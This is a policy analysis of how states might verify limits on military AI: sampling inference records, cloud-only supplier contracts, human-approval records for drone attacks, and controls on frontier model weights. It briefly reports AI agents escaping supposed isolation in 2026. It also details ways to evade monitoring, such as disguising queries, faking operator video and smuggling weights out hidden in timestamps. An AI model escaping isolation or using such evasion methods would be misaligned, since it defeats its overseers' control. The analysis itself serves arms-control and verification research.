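A third difficulty is that a small amount of use can do great harm. Harack and colleagues, writing about biological and cyber weapons, conclude that a verifier would need to examine a large proportion of all uses closely. The same applies to nuclear command, where a single answer could matter more than everything else the model produces in a year.

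Finally, most existing techniques for proving that a model produced a given output take many times longer than running the model to get that output. Harack and colleagues warn that some kinds of oversight may be computationally infeasible without significant technical advances.

Better engineering could largely solve the speed problem, and tools that check records without revealing them could ease the secrecy problem. Neither would make military work less varied or a single misuse less dangerous.

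Deployment rules also depend on control of the hardware, and sometimes of the models. If an army can copy a model freely, monitoring one group of computers doesn't show what the copies do elsewhere. Harack and colleagues discuss two ways to narrow the search. States could keep approved models in a few secured places, or allow monitored hardware to run only models whose fingerprints match approved ones. Both methods provide evidence only about the monitored machines.

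### Declaring a plan and sampling the records

For data centres, Harack and colleagues propose that the prover first declare an inference plan, which sets out how it will use a model. A plan for an army's supply-planning model might give the model's fingerprint and identify the chips it will run on. It might also limit the topics the model may handle, the computing power it may use for each answer, and the questions each class of user may ask. The two sides could examine the plan in a neutral data centre, and the army's chips could stay locked until the plan passed.

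A minimal plan would list only the model and the machines. That could be enough to show that the declared machines run only models inspectors have already approved, and the verifier would not need to see any inputs. Rules about content would also require the army to keep a transcript of every use, containing at least the model's fingerprint, the input, the output and details such as the time.

Inspectors could check these transcripts in much the same way as other data-centre jobs. The verifier would choose a random sample only after receiving a cryptographic commitment to every transcript, so the army could not alter the chosen transcripts or predict which ones would be checked. Software in the neutral facility would test the sample against the plan, and could rerun the model from the same random starting point to confirm a recorded answer. Harack and colleagues think exact repetition is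 possible but would take effort, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists variation between runs among the problems engineers would have to control.

If 1 per cent of uses break the rule and the verifier samples 300, the chance that every sampled use complies is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The verifier therefore has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. This holds whether the army used the model 100,000 times or ten million times, provided the records are complete.

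Sampling also makes slow checks practical. If checking a use takes 100 times as much computation as the use itself, checking all of 100,000 uses would take 100 times the computation the army used for them. Checking 300 would take 30 per cent of the army's computation. Deterrence can require even fewer checks. In the earlier example, where a cheater gains 10 by cheating and loses 30 if discovered in time, inspectors need a 25 per cent chance of discovery, which checking 29 records would provide.

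The numbers get worse quickly as violations become rarer. This table assumes a very large set of records.

| Share of uses that break the rule | Chance that a sample of 300 contains a violation | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | About 30,000 |

If only one use in 100,000 breaks the rule, a sample of 300 records has a 0.3 per cent chance of including it, and the verifier would have to check 95,000 for a 95 per cent chance. Random sampling therefore suits rules against routine misuse, such as staff regularly asking a supply model to rank targets, but is a poor way to enforce a rule against a single forbidden nuclear decision.

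Missing records also make violations harder to detect. If an army uses its model 100,000 times and breaks the rule 1,000 times, a random sample of 300 records has a 95 per cent chance of including a violation. If the army runs 900 of the violations on an undeclared machine, the records contain only 100 violations in 99,100 uses, and the chance falls to 26 per cent. If it runs all 1,000 there, the chance is zero. Tracking chip time, as inspectors might do in large data centres, would help at declared sites. But some capable open models fit on a single chip, so an army needs very little hidden hardware to keep its most sensitive questions out of the records.

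Harack and colleagues suggest that states could agree to open the records only after a set period, which they might change as the agreement matured. A delay would make the scheme easier for armed forces to accept, because old records reveal less about upcoming plans. But states would then discover most violations too late to undo what the cheater had gained. Harack and colleagues also think a military could prove that it follows rules on inference without revealing anything else about its activities, even the location of its computers.

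### The same answer, allowed and forbidden

Even a complete record may not show whether a use broke the rule. Harack and colleagues give the example of a model that finds weaknesses in software. The same output may help a defender repair a system or an attacker break into it.

Many military requests to a model could serve either defence or attack. An engineer might ask it to rank the bridges in a region by how much traffic would stop if each one failed. An army could use that ranking to decide which of its own bridges to guard or which of an enemy's to destroy. Details about the user could help a verifier, since a question from an engineering unit looks more innocent than one from an air operations centre. But the inspected state issues the accounts, and a verifier outside the army can't easily know who used them or where the answer went.

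This ambiguity weakens the sampling scheme. Suppose 1 per cent of the recorded uses are violations and the checks detect only half of the violations they examine. A sample of 300 then has about a 78 per cent chance of exposing at least one, instead of 95 per cent. If the checks also wrongly flag 1 per cent of compliant uses, the sample will contain about three false alarms on average, as many as the real violations. The inspected army could show that these were false alarms only by explaining what it had been doing.

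Limits on theatres run into the same difficulty. If AI-guided drones were banned from a disputed strait, a navy might recover wreckage there and examine the computer. But a planning model can serve an operation in the strait from a data centre on another continent. Its transcripts might mention coordinates, but an officer could supply a local map with every position shifted by the same distance, then shift the answers back. Similarly, an officer could request a plan to attack a protected kind of target, such as a command post, by describing it as a warehouse.

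Negotiators could reduce the ambiguity by banning general models on every computer connected to a nuclear command network, instead of banning AI "in nuclear decisions". Inspectors would then need a list of the computers, their connections and the models on them, but would not have to interpret anyone's purpose. The rule would still miss an officer who read a model's answer on an unconnected computer and repeated it to the people making nuclear decisions. Nuclear-armed states also have strong reasons to keep such a list secret.

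### What a cloud-only contract can show

A rule that keeps general models in data centres and off weapons has a partial precedent in a commercial contract. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified work to the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the company's technology must not be used to direct autonomous weapons, carry out mass domestic surveillance, or make high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

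OpenAI says it supplies the models only through the cloud, so none of them runs on computers in the field, such as those in drones (edge devices). It controls the safety measures around the models and runs classifiers, programs that look for forbidden uses. Its engineers and safety researchers with security clearances take part in the work. OpenAI could end the contract if the government broke the terms.

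The published contract language is looser than the red lines. It lets the department use the system for "all lawful purposes", and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to the weapons and surveillance rules as they stand today, so a later change in policy would not loosen the terms. But the published clause on weapons gives a date only for a 2023 directive on autonomy, not for law and policy in general.

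OpenAI therefore relies on the cloud condition to enforce a red line that the wording alone does not secure. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. That is true of a drone that must keep working when the enemy jams its radio, but a weapon with a dependable link could be controlled by a distant model. A cloud model could also choose a target and send it to a munition guided by a narrow classifier. Keeping the model in the cloud therefore makes some uses impractical, but the supplier has to rely on its own classifiers to detect others.

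Developers disagreed about whether such terms were adequate. *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't*, published by Outlook Business, reports that OpenAI's announcement came days after a public standoff between the department and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a "supply chain risk". According to OpenAI, Anthropic shared its red lines on surveillance and autonomous weapons but did not believe that the contracts it had seen would uphold them. OpenAI claims that its own contract has stronger protections than any earlier agreement for classified use, including Anthropic's. Anthropic's position is given here as its competitor described it, and neither company's assessment is an independent check.

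A supplier that runs a model on its own servers can tell which version is running and how heavily the customer uses it. It can also screen questions and answers with classifiers, and update the classifiers when users find a way around them. Staff who work beside the users may learn what the answers are for, which transcripts would not show. OpenAI's description does not make clear how much of this it can do on the department's classified systems. But a supplier does not see what happens to an answer once it reaches another computer, or how the department uses other companies' models.

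China would learn far less from the arrangement. If its government wanted to know whether OpenAI's models were helping to direct American weapons, it could read the company's announcement and the published clauses. It could not inspect the classifiers or choose records to examine, and OpenAI's cleared employees could not lawfully describe classified work to it. The terms can also change without China's consent. OpenAI announced the agreement on 28 February and published additional language on surveillance on 2 March. If OpenAI found a violation and ended the contract, it would have no duty to tell Beijing why, and the department could buy a model elsewhere.

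The United States would also be unlikely to limit its own forces just because a Chinese developer had published similar terms with the People's Liberation Army. A contract reassures the supplier, and perhaps its employees and customers, but a treaty has to reassure a rival that assumes the supplier and the military are on the same side.

The OpenAI contract offers some encouragement to people designing verification. If the company's description is accurate, a military has agreed to let an outside organisation monitor its use of a general model and hold some of the controls. The supplier already provides things similar to many of the parts an inference plan would need, such as an identified model, rules for its use and automated checks. But a rival would still need a way to trust the results, and a military that trusts a domestic company with its questions may refuse to let a foreign government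 sample them.

A treaty version of the cloud-only rule would also require proof that no general model is running on a weapon. This brings back the difficulties of inspecting weapons, and a limit on memory might ease them only for small weapons. Negotiators would have to decide whether a warship's own server room is a data centre, where the model would be legal, or part of a weapon, where it would be banned.

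### Classified networks and sudden crises

A verifier can't be sure that it has records from every classified network, because governments don't publish lists of them. Many of these networks have no internet connection, so monitoring equipment can't send records to anyone outside. Someone would have to carry the records out, and the owner would want to inspect whatever left the building. Isolation can also fail. In 2026, AI agents that were supposedly isolated reached outside systems.

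An army could at first release only the cryptographic commitments and keep the transcripts secret. The commitments would not reveal what anyone had asked, but a sudden rise in the number coming from a planning model could warn an enemy of an operation. The army could hide the rise by issuing the same number of commitments every hour, adding dummy records when real use was low. The verifier would then need proof that the dummy records did not conceal real uses.

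Crises cause the most trouble for deployment limits, because the context can change while the software stays the same. To break a narrowness limit, an army must replace a narrow model with a general one, but it may be able to break a deployment limit with a system it is already running legally. Suppose an agreement lets a model summarise radar reports for a training exercise. If real missiles appear and a commander asks for the same summary before recommending a nuclear response, the use may become illegal within minutes, yet an inspector who checked the software's fingerprint would find no change.

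Annual sampling would probably miss a short burst of forbidden use. If an army recorded 100,000 uses in a year, including 40 forbidden ones during one night of crisis, a random sample of 300 would have about an 11 per cent chance of containing a forbidden use. The verifier could do much better by sampling only that night's records. If there were 500 of them, a random sample of 36 would have at least a 95 per cent chance of including a forbidden use. But those records would show how the army interpreted its enemy's moves, what it feared and which responses it considered, so it would have more reason to withhold them than any others.

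## Are limits on autonomy in lethal decisions easier to verify?

A limit on autonomy requires a person to choose or approve what a weapon attacks. Attacks are easier for inspectors to detect than questions typed into a planning model, because people outside the army usually notice an attack. But the damage doesn't show whether a person or a program chose the target, so inspectors need another way to find out.

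A limit on autonomy in lethal decisions regulates the human role, however general the model is. It prohibits a narrow munition that attacks without an order but allows a general model that only drafts plans. Some autonomous weapons don't use AI, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out.

Weapons experts distinguish several degrees of human involvement. When a human is "in the loop", they select the target and order the attack. When a human is "on the loop", the weapon attacks by itself unless they stop it. A fully autonomous weapon needs no supervisor, so whoever launches it may not know what it will hit, or when. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, propose banning autonomous attacks but exempting supervised defences against incoming missiles, because a crew may have no time to react. They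 wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which supports a ban.

### Two more years of talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members meet to review it every five years. Before the review conference in Geneva in November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be legally binding. Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other campaign groups urged states to spend one year turning these elements into a binding protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

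The conference instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, Anews reported. In October, 163 states had supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations, but the convention works by consensus, so a few governments can block a decision. Russia obstructed tougher terms and the United States did not support binding rules, according to a Guardian report summarised in LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate says "develop" instead.

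The conference's president said the next two years would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under the laws of war and which they can only regulate, so inspectors have no settled rule to check yet. Verification has also had little attention. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, finds this striking because it was prominent in earlier arms control debates, where opponents sometimes used doubts about it as a pretext. If Lamberth and Scharre are right that a treaty's legal status matters less than fear of a rival's response, two years of arguing over whether the rules should bind could leave the harder problem unaddressed.

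### What Trump and Xi agreed, and what American policy allows

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Geneva conference. The next day US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed people should always take part in military decisions made by AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence" or SI. He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The agreement he described covers much more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons.

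It is hard to say how much more, because The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent also described a narrower promise in the same interview, that "no major military operation" should begin without a person involved. A general who orders an offensive would clearly satisfy that promise, even if thousands of drones then pick their own targets. Those drones would be illegal if people had to take part in every military decision that AI makes.

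According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". But neither government has publicly explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two governments would also have to decide which actions count as major. Fakti.bg's *Trump and Xi agree on human control over military AI* reports that Bessent's remarks left it unclear whether the two sides had agreed on a written mechanism.

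American policy seems closer to the narrow version. The main document is the defence department's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, and OpenAI's contract of February 2026 cites its 2023 edition. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) explains that American doctrine calls for "appropriate human judgment" over the use of force. The department pursues this through testing, operator training and robust design, and does not require a person to control every attack directly. The directive also calls for reviews after software updates, but does not define which changes to an AI model are "substantial" enough to need one.

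Meanwhile, the department is expanding its use of autonomy. On 30 September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to build up the military's AI and drone capabilities. In June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human judgement and accountability as the forces adopt AI, but Congress had passed neither by late November.

### The same drone, with or without a human

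A ban on all armed drones would be fairly easy to check, because inspectors can see bomb bays, guns and the points under the wings where missiles attach. Altmann, a physicist who studies disarmament, would prefer such a ban but thinks it is too late, since around 40 countries already have armed drones. A rule that allows remotely operated drones but forbids autonomous ones is much harder to check, because the same aircraft can operate either way. Gubrud and Altmann warn that switching between them could be "as simple as throwing a (software) switch".

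The outside of a vehicle can suggest that it is autonomous but can't rule that out. Gubrud (2014) observes in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that a vehicle with neither a cockpit nor a link to a distant operator is almost certainly autonomous. But a vehicle that has a link may still be able to attack without it.

Outsiders have struggled to establish what happened even in a prominent case. A 2021 UN report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the drone this way but acknowledged that Turkish systems were capable of it.

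Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, suggests looking for evidence in combat. A drone that reacts faster than any person could is suspicious, and so are hundreds of drones that adapt together to unexpected events, because an army would struggle to find and coordinate enough operators. Large numbers alone are not enough evidence, because the drones could be following pre-programmed routes. Investigators might learn more from wreckage, because a drone that had no means of receiving instructions by radio or fibre-optic cable must have attacked by itself. These clues would help most against an army that used autonomous weapons openly and often. They would probably fail to expose an army that kept its drones under human control most of the time and let them attack alone only when the enemy jammed their radios.

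Human approval can also be a formality. Suppose targeting software proposes 300 targets in a ten-hour shift and an officer approves 297, spending two minutes on each proposal. The software may be very accurate, or the officer may have stopped checking, and a record of the approvals would look the same either way. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that people often defer to flawed recommendations, especially under time pressure. An army could test its officers in exercises by adding false targets to the list and counting how many they reject, but it would have little reason to show a rival the results.

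Gubrud and Altmann found that the edition of Directive 3000.09 then in force did not solve this problem. It treated a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator "selected" the target, but did not say what selecting involved. It could mean moving a cursor over the target, or just saying "go" when the software offered one. Gubrud and Altmann would require one deliberate action to select the target whenever there is any doubt about which target is meant, and another to attack it. The commander would also need enough information to tell soldiers from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment, or even on a machine's processing of raw sensor data. Read strictly, this last requirement would rule out many drones now flown by remote control, since software processes most of what their operators see.

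### Can the AI reach the trigger?

Inspectors could avoid judging the officer's state of mind by showing that the weapon's AI cannot fire it. Harack and colleagues think states could already inspect such physical limits if they were willing to reveal enough of the design. Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification* (2021) explains how an inspection might work.

Mittelsteadt, then an AI policy fellow at Syracuse University, argues that inspectors would not need to read all of a weapon's software, even though a forbidden program could hide anywhere in it. A drone is made up of subsystems for jobs such as navigation, communications and firing. The owner could keep most of them closed as "quarantine zones", and inspectors would assume that these contain AI. The few that matter, above all the one that releases the weapon, would be open to inspectors as "verification zones".

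Inspectors would then trace every route by which an order to fire can reach the release mechanism. The drone fails if an order could come from a closed zone, since AI might have sent it, and passes if orders can come only from a source that inspectors can examine and trace back to a person. Its fuel system and most of its other software can stay secret.

The simplest way to separate the zones is to have no wire or radio link between them. Where they have to communicate, engineers could install a checkpoint, a program that accepts only certain instructions from certain sources. A checkpoint might let the navigation AI send target coordinates to the weapon but block any command to fire. The program should be short enough for an inspector to understand, but the checkpoint might slow the weapon down.

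An army would want to keep the drone's encrypted radio closed to inspectors, but the drone would then fail the inspection because commands to fire arrive through that radio. To solve this, the operator's console could attach a digital signature to each command, which the checkpoint would check before releasing the weapon. The radio could then pass commands on but could not forge them.

The signature would also have to cover the target. Otherwise a person could approve an attack on a tank, and the navigation AI could send the coordinates of a bus before the weapon fired. But if the target is moving, the drone itself has to keep updating the target's position after the person approves the attack. Inspectors would then have to examine the drone's tracking software, which is some of its most sensitive software.

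Limits on autonomy are even harder to verify for munitions that destroy themselves by crashing into the target, because steering and attacking are the same thing for them. Engineers could put the fuze in an open zone and require a person to arm it, but after that the steering software determines what the munition hits. Mittelsteadt's method therefore suits an aircraft that carries missiles better than it suits the cheap exploding drones that armies now use in huge numbers.

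Mittelsteadt also proposes a quicker check that doesn't require examining software. Inspectors would look for AI chips, which run neural networks much faster than ordinary processors do. If the firing subsystem has no such chip and no connection to one, AI probably doesn't control it. He calls this a blunt instrument, suitable for a first look, and warns that an ordinary processor may be enough for a small drone. For example, the image classifier considered earlier needs about 8 billion operations per picture, so at two pictures a second it needs 16 billion operations a second, which a cheap modern processor can manage. Kallenborn is therefore too confident when he calls the absence of an AI chip strong evidence that a drone lacks autonomy. The check is more useful for a large combat aircraft, which has to process far more data at high speed.

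### A sealed record of every attack

Gubrud and Altmann would instead check after each attack that a person had controlled it. They consider it virtually impossible to verify that software has no autonomous option, and they expect armies to reject the necessary inspections as far too intrusive anyway.

Suppose an operator uses a drone to attack a truck. The console records the video the operator saw, the commands, and a view of the operator's hands on the controls. The weapon works only with physical keys, which identify the operator and the responsible commander. The army keeps all of this.

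At the moment of the command, a device attached to the console computes a hash of the record, a short code that serves as a cryptographic commitment, and stores it with the time. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because both sides would know exactly how it works. The code and time then go by radio to another glass box on the drone, which separately detects the weapon firing and records the time. If the console logged the command at 14:03:10 and the drone fired at 14:03:25, the order of events is consistent with human control. The code's presence on the drone also shows that the console and drone were in contact.

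An international organisation would collect the codes during periodic inspections. Nobody can reconstruct the video from them. Months later, the organisation could ask for the full record of the attack on the truck and compute its hash again. If the hash matched the code it had collected, the army could not have altered the record since the inspection.

In his 2024 version, Altmann suggests choosing attacks to check at random or in response to suspicion, after a delay of perhaps months but not much more than a year. He thinks the extra cost would be negligible because armed forces already routinely record their remote attacks. A munition that destroys itself would send its data back to the console just before impact, since nobody could retrieve a data recorder from it.

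This scheme has a clear advantage over sampling an army's use of a planning model. The owner of a truck knows when a drone has destroyed it, but a rival may never suspect that a record is missing if an officer uses a model on an undeclared computer. After a drone attack, the organisation could ask which code belongs to it, and an army with no answer would have to explain why. But the enemy could abuse this procedure by challenging whichever attacks it most wanted to learn about. Gubrud and Altmann would require evidence of a violation before anyone has to open a record, and the organisation would have to apply that rule firmly.

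Sealing the records lets inspectors confirm that the army hasn't altered them since the attack, but not that they were genuine to begin with. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that it is difficult to prove a particular person gave a command, and they wrote before AI could produce convincing video. An army might now generate footage of an operator's hands in advance and feed it to the console while a program gives the orders. Cameras that digitally sign their recordings would make this harder, but inspectors would then have to check the cameras too.

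Nobody has built the system. Altmann says that engineers still need to develop and test the glass boxes, and that researchers have yet to study systematically how states might cheat. A trial could use simulated drone attacks rather than real weapons. One team would run the attacks, secretly automating some of them, and another would try to identify the automated ones from the records. iPRAW's *Verifying LAWS Regulation* (2019), a four-page overview by a panel of experts, discusses challenges and possible solutions for policymakers but does not set out its own verification regime.

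The number of weapons also matters. Kallenborn writes that Russia and Ukraine have each built and fielded more than a million drones. If inspectors spent ten minutes registering each of a million drones and checking its glass box, the work would take about 167,000 hours, or a year for some 83 full-time inspectors. A treaty organisation could afford that, but small workshops build many of these drones close to the front for soldiers who fly them within days, and few of those soldiers would wait for an inspector.

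### Updates, automated operators and lost links

**Later software changes** are a problem mainly for Mittelsteadt's approach. An army can replace a checkpoint, which is only a program, after the inspectors leave, whereas a technician would have to open the drone to restore a missing wire. He suggests that inspectors take a hash of the open software and compare it at the next visit. They could also keep a scrambled copy that runs like the original but is meant to be unreadable. However, the US defence research agency DARPA estimated that people could unscramble code protected by the best existing methods with about a day's work.

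Mittelsteadt's most unusual idea is to monitor the faint radiation that electronics emit as they run code. A sensor on the drone could learn the normal patterns and raise an alarm at unfamiliar ones. In research funded by DARPA, a similar method detected more than 99 per cent of malicious software inserted into a system. Mittelsteadt says that ageing chips, power lines and radar jammers could also change the signal. If 10,000 drones each flew ten hours a month, and each produced one false alarm per 1,000 hours, inspectors would receive about 100 false alarms a month. The sensor would also miss an autonomous mode that was already installed but not running, and an army would probably keep such a mode switched off in peacetime.

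Software updates are much less of a problem for sealed records, which document attacks rather than software. If an army switches its drones to autonomous mode, the attacks that follow will have no matching human command. But inspectors might not open the records until a year after a surprise offensive, too late for punishment to reverse the attacker's gains. If those gains were large enough, even the certainty of being caught would not deter the attack.

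**Automated remote commands** could defeat an inspection of the drone. Inspectors might confirm that the drone fires only on a signed order from its console, while a program at the console signs the orders. Mittelsteadt would have inspectors trace commands back to a person, so they would also need to inspect the control station, which an army may guard more closely than the drone. Gubrud and Altmann designed their keys and cameras for this problem, and an army would need to fake them convincingly every time. Neither method would catch an officer who presses the button whenever the software prompts him.

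If a drone can't fire without a signed order, an enemy can stop it from attacking by jamming its radio, so armies have a strong reason to want autonomy. Negotiators might let a drone finish an attack that a person approved before the link failed. But a drone flying at 20 metres a second takes five minutes to travel 6 kilometres, and in that time the approved truck may have driven off and an ambulance parked in its place. A short time limit on each approval would reduce this danger but not remove it.

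Jamming could also make an army that followed the rules look guilty. In the original scheme, the console sends its code to the drone just after the attack, so if the link fails in those few seconds, the drone's box holds no proof of human control. The console could instead send a code when the operator approves the target. That would leave evidence on the drone before the most dangerous part of its flight, but it would not show that the operator was still in contact at the end.

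Sealed records seem strongest at protecting the weapon's design, because inspectors don't need to read the drone's software. The codes are not quite as harmless as Gubrud and Altmann suggest when they call them strings of gibberish. Each has a time attached, so anyone who stole the database could see when and how often the army attacked. Opening a record would reveal more, since the video shows how good the drone's camera is, and a camera may stay in service for years after the battle. Gubrud and Altmann would let a state reveal only selected details, but the console would then have to hash the video, commands and identities separately, because inspectors can check a single hash only against the whole record.

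Mittelsteadt's inspections reveal part of the weapon before it is used. He expects armies to keep secret technology out of the open zones and look for their advantage elsewhere. He accepts that openness brings some risk of hacking, and that current weapons may be too interconnected to divide into such zones. Armies would probably have to introduce the design as they replace old weapons.

A limit on autonomy is easier to check than a limit on generality in one important respect. Inspectors can look for a human command to a particular weapon at a particular time, and don't have to rule out an open-ended list of abilities. Harack and colleagues rate rules on AI-enabled weapons as hard to verify, but they are thinking mainly of detailed rules on how mobile devices behave, and sealed records avoid much of that difficulty. The evidence comes late, however, and it shows more reliably that someone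 gave a command than that someone made a decision.

### Defining AI weapons by what they do

Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who include researchers at Harvard and the US Army War College, propose to stop relying on labels such as "human in the loop", because a munition may switch between human approval and autonomous attack during one mission, and a system that only advises a commander can still influence who is killed. They propose extra oversight for any military system that contributes to decisions about lethal force with some degree of autonomy, "with or without human oversight", if its dependence on machine learning brings risks particular to AI, such as misidentifying targets in unfamiliar terrain.

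This definition removes the incentive to add a token human, since an officer's approval doesn't exempt a system. The list of examples includes exploding drones such as Russia's Lancet, but also Project Maven, an American system that helps find targets, and Israel's Lavender. It leaves out older weapons that follow simple, predictable rules, such as the Harpy, an Israeli munition from the 1980s that homes in on radar signals.

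They also want to ban "AI generals", systems that give battlefield orders to human soldiers. Under an ordinary limit on autonomy, a soldier who fires because an AI system told him to would count as the human in the loop.

For most systems, the definition leads to testing rather than a ban. States would agree on common standards, such as how well a targeting model must perform in places it was not trained for, and a voluntary international group would keep revising them. Each government would then test its own weapons with its own staff. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that this protects the designs. It probably does, but it leaves rivals with little more than the government's word that its weapons meet the standards. They suggest that the group could coordinate audits and verify compliance, but they do not explain how it would do so inside a country's weapons programme.

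An inspector might find the definition harder to apply than a rule about human approval. A drone that uses a neural network may follow a vehicle in the same way as one that uses conventional software, but only the first would need the extra oversight. The inspector would have to examine their software to tell them apart, as they would to distinguish a narrow model from a general one.

### A norm that each state checks for itself

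Some supporters of limits on autonomy would accept weak verification, because a public norm can restrain states even without inspections. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect several bans that have no compliance measures, including the protocol on blinding lasers in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions rely partly on campaigners to publish reports on which countries comply.

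National reviews could strengthen such a norm. Officers have their own reasons to distrust a weapon that might attack friendly troops or start a fight nobody ordered, and a formal review lets them object before it enters service. Gubrud and Altmann would also legally require soldiers to refuse to take part in violations and to report them. They expect powerful autonomous weapons to need extensive testing, which is hard to conceal when many people know it is illegal. This argument is more convincing for coordinated swarms than for simple weapons. For example, Kallenborn mentions hobbyists who have built autonomous paintball turrets at home.

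The comparison with blinding lasers is probably too optimistic. Few armies thought they needed to blind people, whereas autonomy lets a drone keep fighting when its radio is jammed and react faster than an enemy's crew. The norm is also forming late. Altmann wrote in 2024 that armies did not yet depend on weapons that search an area for targets by themselves, but that the chance for a preventive ban might be gone within a few years. He noted possible early uses in Libya and Ukraine.

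National reviews also let the reviewing state interpret the rule. Under Directive 3000.09, American officials decide how much human judgement is appropriate and which updates are large enough to require another review. A careful official may stop a dangerous weapon that no foreign inspector would have seen. But China can read only the directive, not the reviews, and the department can rewrite the directive without China's agreement. Britain's 2024 guidance on military AI proposes third-party audits and a list of decisions that no machine may make. These would give outsiders somewhat more to examine, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that the guidance isn't binding either.

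## Are limits on access to frontier model weights easier to verify?

A limit on access to weights controls who can hold a frontier model, regardless of how they use it. The weights of a trained model are a large computer file. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model without the developer's permission, retrain it on military data, stop it from refusing some requests and make unlimited copies. Most users don't have the file. They send questions to the developer's servers, so the developer can read the questions, refuse them or close the account.

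A limit on access to frontier model weights looks easier to check than a limit on generality, because an inspector can tell whether two files are identical without judging what either model can do. But inspectors would again have to establish an absence, in this case that no unauthorized copy exists, and they couldn't do this by examining the original file, because copying doesn't change it.

### What outsiders could observe

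How much of a state's compliance a rival could observe depends on which of three rules states adopt. A transfer ban would prohibit a state and its companies from giving frontier weights to foreign militaries. A release ban would prohibit anyone from publishing the weights of models above an agreed capability level. An own-use ban would prohibit a state's forces from running frontier models at all, including those its own companies trained.

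**The release ban** is by far the easiest to check, because a rival can download the published weights, test them in private for as long as it likes, and even retrain the model to bring out abilities that the developer suppressed. States would still have to agree on the tests and the threshold. The bigger problem is that nobody can recall a published file, so inspectors would discover nearly every violation, but too late to reverse it.

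Governments would therefore have to test models before publication, and they have already done something close to this. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, describes the weights as not yet released and found the model significantly worse at cyber tasks than the latest frontier models. Eleven days was enough for a preliminary assessment, but neither body could have stopped a Chinese company from publishing.

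Breaking **the transfer ban** would leave less evidence. Spies might notice a contract, visiting engineers or a new server room at a foreign headquarters. The transfer itself could be an encrypted download or a drive in a diplomatic bag, and the recipient on paper could be a civilian ministry. Harack and colleagues examine the opposite kind of agreement, in which one state shares AI knowledge or chips with another. They find that the main limit on these deals is the recipient's ability to show that it won't use what it receives against the sender, and they expect only marginal improvement in the next few years.

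**The own-use ban** is the hardest to check, because the state already has the weights or can get them from its own companies. Inspectors would have to search classified networks for a file. Listing the fingerprints of banned files would not help much, since changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. Software in a neutral data centre could recognise a lightly retrained model by comparing the weights themselves, which stay close to the original, but the army would first have to hand over every model it runs.

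A model's size is a better clue. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), a Japanese report on work by the analyst firm RedMonk, describes Kimi K3 as too large to run locally in practice. An army that uses a model of this size needs a substantial group of chips, so inspectors would do better to look for the chips than for the weights file. The own-use ban would then depend on the same inventories and records as a limit on computing power.

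### Following one copy

An agreement could let an American company supply an ally's defence ministry with one copy of a planning model, for use on one declared group of machines. If the model had 2 trillion weights, stored at half a byte each, they would take up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

The company first has to keep its own copy of the weights secure. A thief with a one-gigabit-per-second link could send out the whole file in a little over two hours. If the company limited outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, the theft would take more than 11 days, yet the servers could still send about 250,000 tokens of text each second. A careful thief would hide the file among legitimate answers. Harack and colleagues mention that data can be stored in the last digits of timestamps and other numbers, where it looks like noise. A thief who could use only 1 per cent of the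 permitted traffic would need about three years. Limiting traffic would not prevent an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive.

The company then makes the copy and encrypts it so that only the ally's declared machines can read it. When the file arrives, the chips' security features provide a fingerprint, which the company compares with its own record. Engineers could probably build most of this with existing technology.

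Once the ally controls the machines, its engineers might extract the decrypted weights from memory, because current chips offer no dependable protection against a state that can take them apart. One possible safeguard is the sealed shipping container that Harack and colleagues suggest for military data centres. If the container lost contact for more than an agreed number of seconds, the ally would have to bring it in for inspection. They call the idea highly speculative. It also suits peacetime better than war, when an enemy would be trying to cut the ally's communications.

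The ally would also struggle to prove that it has no second copy. Nuclear inspectors can weigh the material that enters and leaves a plant and ask about any shortfall, but copying a file leaves nothing missing. A verifier could check one machine at a time by filling all its memory with random numbers and then requesting some of them back. If the machine returned them quickly and correctly, it would have no room left for the weights, but this test would not detect a copy on a drive stored elsewhere.

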